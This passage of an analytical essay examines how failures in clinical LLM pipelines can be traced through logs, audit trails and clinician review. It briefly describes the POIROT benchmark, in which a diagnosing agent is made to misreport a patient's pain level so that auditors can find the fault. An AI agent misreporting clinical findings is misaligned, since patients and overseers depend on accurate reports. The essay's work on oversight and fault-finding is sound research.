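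Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR misses, because doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. It probably misses many, since in a larger test the 100 sentences it picked included only about 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had marked as reflected in the doctor's account.

The software might also miss the apixaban date because it reports only sentences unrelated to the summary. The checking stage classifies each sentence as directly stated in the summary, indirectly related to it, or unrelated. A sentence that adds a time to something in the summary counts as indirectly related, so "Restart on day 3", which adds a time to "apixaban: held", could well go unreported. A quarter of the sentences checked for the 25 summaries fell into the indirect group. A hospital that cares about dates would have to report that group too, and accept more false alarms.

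Even a correct alarm doesn't show which stage lost the information. To find that stage, the reviewer has to look for the missing fact in each stage's output. The software could help by checking its 100 sentences against the medication list as well as the summary, for perhaps another 3 cents.

### Why extraction errors are easier to trace than diagnostic ones

Once reviewers know that the date is missing, they can find where it was lost by comparing a note with a list. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* (Ge, Sun and Wang, 2026), a review of 24 studies, explains why it is harder to trace an error in a diagnosis to a particular piece of evidence. A reviewer can check an extracted item, such as a current medicine, against the record, but a diagnosis turns conflicting or incomplete evidence into one judgement about the patient.

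Suppose a pipeline wrongly concludes that a patient's blackouts are not epileptic. The notes mention a normal brain-wave recording, a bitten tongue and a witness who saw no shaking. The pipeline may have extracted all three facts correctly but given too little weight to the bitten tongue. The log has no field for how much each fact counted, and the model's written reasoning may not reflect it.

Rerunning the stage is also less helpful here. Ge and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's predictions of seizure type changed between days for a third of patients. A reviewer who deleted the mention of the bitten tongue from the input would therefore need many runs to see whether it affected the prediction.

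Explicit rules make a judgement easier to trace. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes a system that extracts facts from medical records and then applies logical rules to them. In 300 cases, its error analysis attributed 22 failures to extraction and six to invented doses, and found fewer errors in the logic than in extraction. In another 28 cases the expert reviewers had disagreed, so the system may have been right. A team that needs traceable diagnoses could do the same, with a language model extracting the facts and ordinary code applying the guideline, if the guideline is precise enough to program.

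### What published clinical systems record

*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for signs that a headache has a dangerous cause. An orchestrator reads the case and chooses among seven specialist agents, one for each warning sign, such as a sudden onset. It records which agents it chose, a reason of at most 30 words, and quotations from the case. The system also lists which agents have finished and saves a trace of each case for debugging.

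The orchestrator sometimes failed to call an agent, particularly when it ran on a small model. A separate function therefore compares the agents that should have run with those that did, and runs any that are missing. This is a good way to catch a skipped step, but it depends on where the list of expected agents comes from. One passage in the paper suggests that the list comes from the orchestrator's selections, in which case the function can't catch an agent that the orchestrator never selected.

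The researchers tested five open models on 90 cases. The best F1 score was 0.605, which they considered too low for clinical use. F1 accounts for both missed signs and false alarms, and a perfect system scores 1. In one failure shown in the paper, a patient had two warning signs, but the output mentions only one. It has no entry from the specialist agent for the other sign, so a reader can't tell whether that agent missed the sign or never ran. The saved trace would probably show which happened, but the researchers don't report using traces this way, or how often the orchestrator failed to call an agent.

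Choi, Bae and Na (2026), in *End-to-End PET/CT Interpretation and Quantification with an LLM-Orchestrated AI Agent*, ran an agent on scans of 170 patients with lung cancer. PET/CT scans show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, as tumours often do. The agent selected images from the raw files, aligned them, ran software that outlines tumours, had a vision model interpret the pictures, and drafted a report. The researchers logged all its reasoning steps, tool inputs, tool outputs and errors. They compared its findings with the original clinical reports:

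| Finding | Detected when present | Ruled out when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Main tumour | 170 of 170 | No such patients |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 84 of 99 (84.8%) | 28 of 71 (39.4%) |
| Distant spread | 33 of 47 (70.2%) | 80 of 123 (65.0%) |

The researchers sorted the 58 errors on lymph nodes and the 57 on distant spread by what was on the scan, such as harmless uptake that the agent mistook for cancer. They did not sort the errors by pipeline stage, so a builder can't tell from the paper whether to replace the outlining software or the vision model. A builder might be able to tell from the logs, but the researchers selected only a subset of the traces for analysis and don't report whether they located any faults by reading them.

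The abstract reports that all 170 runs finished, while the results mention one failure. This may be because the agent could still draft a report from a purely visual reading when a measurement failed. The log should mark any run that used this fallback, so that nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, present a design that they have not built. Each claim in the system's advice would link to a guideline or study. The log would hold the question, hashes of the patient data, the sources retrieved, the passages behind each claim and an identifier for the answer. A reviewer could "replay" an entry by reading back the steps without running them again. The design would help find a misquoted guideline. It would be less useful for finding a missing restart date, because its checks start from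 the claims in the answer and the log would hold no readable copy of the notes.

None of these three papers measured whether the logs helped anyone find a fault. Alu and Oluwadare plan to test their system with 50 to 60 clinicians, but they would measure speed, usability, workload and trust. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to assess the auditability of a stroke system, among other things, but the outcomes they define are accuracy, safety and the effect on doctors' decisions. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* reviewed 21 systems, of which 12 had explicit audit mechanisms. Clinicians rated one of the 21 at 4.8 out of 5 for traceability, but this rating reflects their opinion of the system and doesn't show whether they could find a mistake with it.

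*POIROT* (2026) comes closer because it tests fault-finding directly, though with AI agents as the auditors. The researchers planted believable faults in a multi-agent system for children's rehabilitation. In one, the agent acting as the diagnosing doctor misreports the patient's level of pain. A fault can come from any combination of seven sources, including the patient, the parent or guardian, and the communication channels. A random guess among the 128 possible combinations has less than a 0.8% chance of being right. If most cases have a single fault, that baseline is too easy to beat, because someone who knew this could guess correctly one time in seven.

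No published trial seems to have had people investigate the same clinical failures with and without the logs yet. TraceElephant made a similar comparison, but it used language models instead of people, and the tasks were not clinical. A clinical trial should include both specialist and non-specialist reviewers, because a plausible analysis can contain errors that a non-expert won't see, as *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* warns.

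### Clinical algorithmic audit trails

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, proposes a standard record for language models that influence treatment, called a clinical algorithmic audit trail. For each clinically important interaction, it would contain:

- hashes that identify the versions of the model and its knowledge base;
- the sources the system retrieved;
- the prompt and the exact output, with a timestamp that reveals tampering;
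- the model's confidence, or an outside estimate of it;
- whether the clinician approved, modified or rejected the output, how long the review took, and any reason for overriding it.

The hospital would keep the record for as long as it keeps medical records, which Xu puts at 7 to 30 years. Developers could see the parts about their own models.

Xu argues that traceability is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. A trail can show what went into the model, what came out and what the clinician did, but not why the model produced that output or whether the review step suits the way clinicians work. Xu would therefore combine it with methods for explaining models, estimates of uncertainty, studies of how clinicians use the system, and monitoring after release. This seems right, since even a perfect trail for the apixaban run wouldn't establish who should have noticed that the list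 had no place for a date, or ensure that anybody added one.

Traceability seems necessary for dividing responsibility and for choosing a repair, but not always for compensating the patient. If a developer is liable for harm regardless of fault, a patient can receive compensation before anyone knows which stage failed. Xu proposes this arrangement for systems that act without meaningful human review. The audit trail would matter later, when the developer, the hospital and others divide the cost.

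Xu would store patient data in the prompt as hashes or tokens where feasible, so a reviewer looking for a lost sentence would need a way to retrieve the original text. It is also unclear whether a call in the middle of a pipeline, such as the extractor's, counts as clinically important. If it doesn't, the trail would omit the medication list.

The proposal also gives clinicians little protection when the error is an omission. Xu would shift some liability from the clinician to the developer if an output was wrong, included fabricated support or false confidence, and was too hard to verify in normal working conditions. An omission alone doesn't meet this test, so it wouldn't help the doctor who signed the apixaban summary. Yet omissions were by far the more common error in the 147 summaries that Lin and colleagues cite.

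Xu acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal in a hospital, that it could be expensive, and that the necessary standards for exchanging data don't yet exist at scale.

### The clinician as a component

A doctor who approves drafts is a stage of the pipeline, like the extractor. The doctor's input is whatever the screen shows, and the output is an edited or approved summary. The hospital can log this stage too, but the entries are harder to interpret.

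| Entry | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Which documents were on the screen, and for how long | Whether the doctor read them |
| Editing | Which words the doctor changed | Whether an unchanged draft means agreement or inattention |
| Approval | Who accepted the draft, and when | Whether that person had the time and information to judge it |

The doctor in the apixaban run was not necessarily careless to spend 40 seconds on the draft without opening the notes. The doctor may have read the notes that morning or believed that the checker had already compared the draft with them.

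Xu distinguishes formal oversight, where a review step merely exists, from meaningful oversight, where reviewers have enough time and information, are competent to judge the output, and do not habitually accept nearly everything. As a provisional warning sign, Xu suggests that if clinicians accept more than 95% of a system's outputs, the hospital should reconsider whether it is in effect operating without human review.

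An acceptance rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret without the error rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious omission. A doctor who catches all 30 accepts 97% of the drafts, and one who catches none accepts 100%, so both exceed the threshold. The share of faulty drafts that the doctor corrected is more useful. Somebody has to recheck a sample of approved drafts against the notes to estimate it.

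In the stroke study by Yan and colleagues, doctors chose the right treatment in 73.1% of decisions without the system and 88.6% with it. That is a large gain, but average accuracy doesn't show how often doctors rejected the system's advice when it was wrong.

An investigator can't repeat the original doctor's review, but can show the same screen to other doctors. Suppose ten doctors who don't know the case each get 40 seconds with the apixaban draft, and nine approve it. Replacing or retraining the original doctor would then probably change little, so the hospital should change the screen or the time allowed. Investigators of human error call this a substitution test. It is an imperfect control because people tend to look more carefully when they know they're being tested.

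Without such a test, the record can mainly shift blame to the clinician. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and described oversight that turns into rubber-stamping. They also cited research in which people working with AI blamed themselves for failures and credited the system with successes. Logging can reinforce this habit because it typically records the doctor's name and actions to the second, but not the managers' decision about how many drafts each doctor should review in an hour. If reading the notes would have revealed the gap, the doctor has a degree of responsibility of 1, but so do the extractor and the checker.

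The hospital can make the record fairer by logging the conditions of each review: how many drafts were waiting, which documents were available on screen, what the doctor had been told about the checker, and who had approved the arrangement. It should also decide in advance who may use the timing data and for what. Doctors who expect managers to discipline them for short reviews may leave drafts open for longer, and the record would show more oversight than there was.
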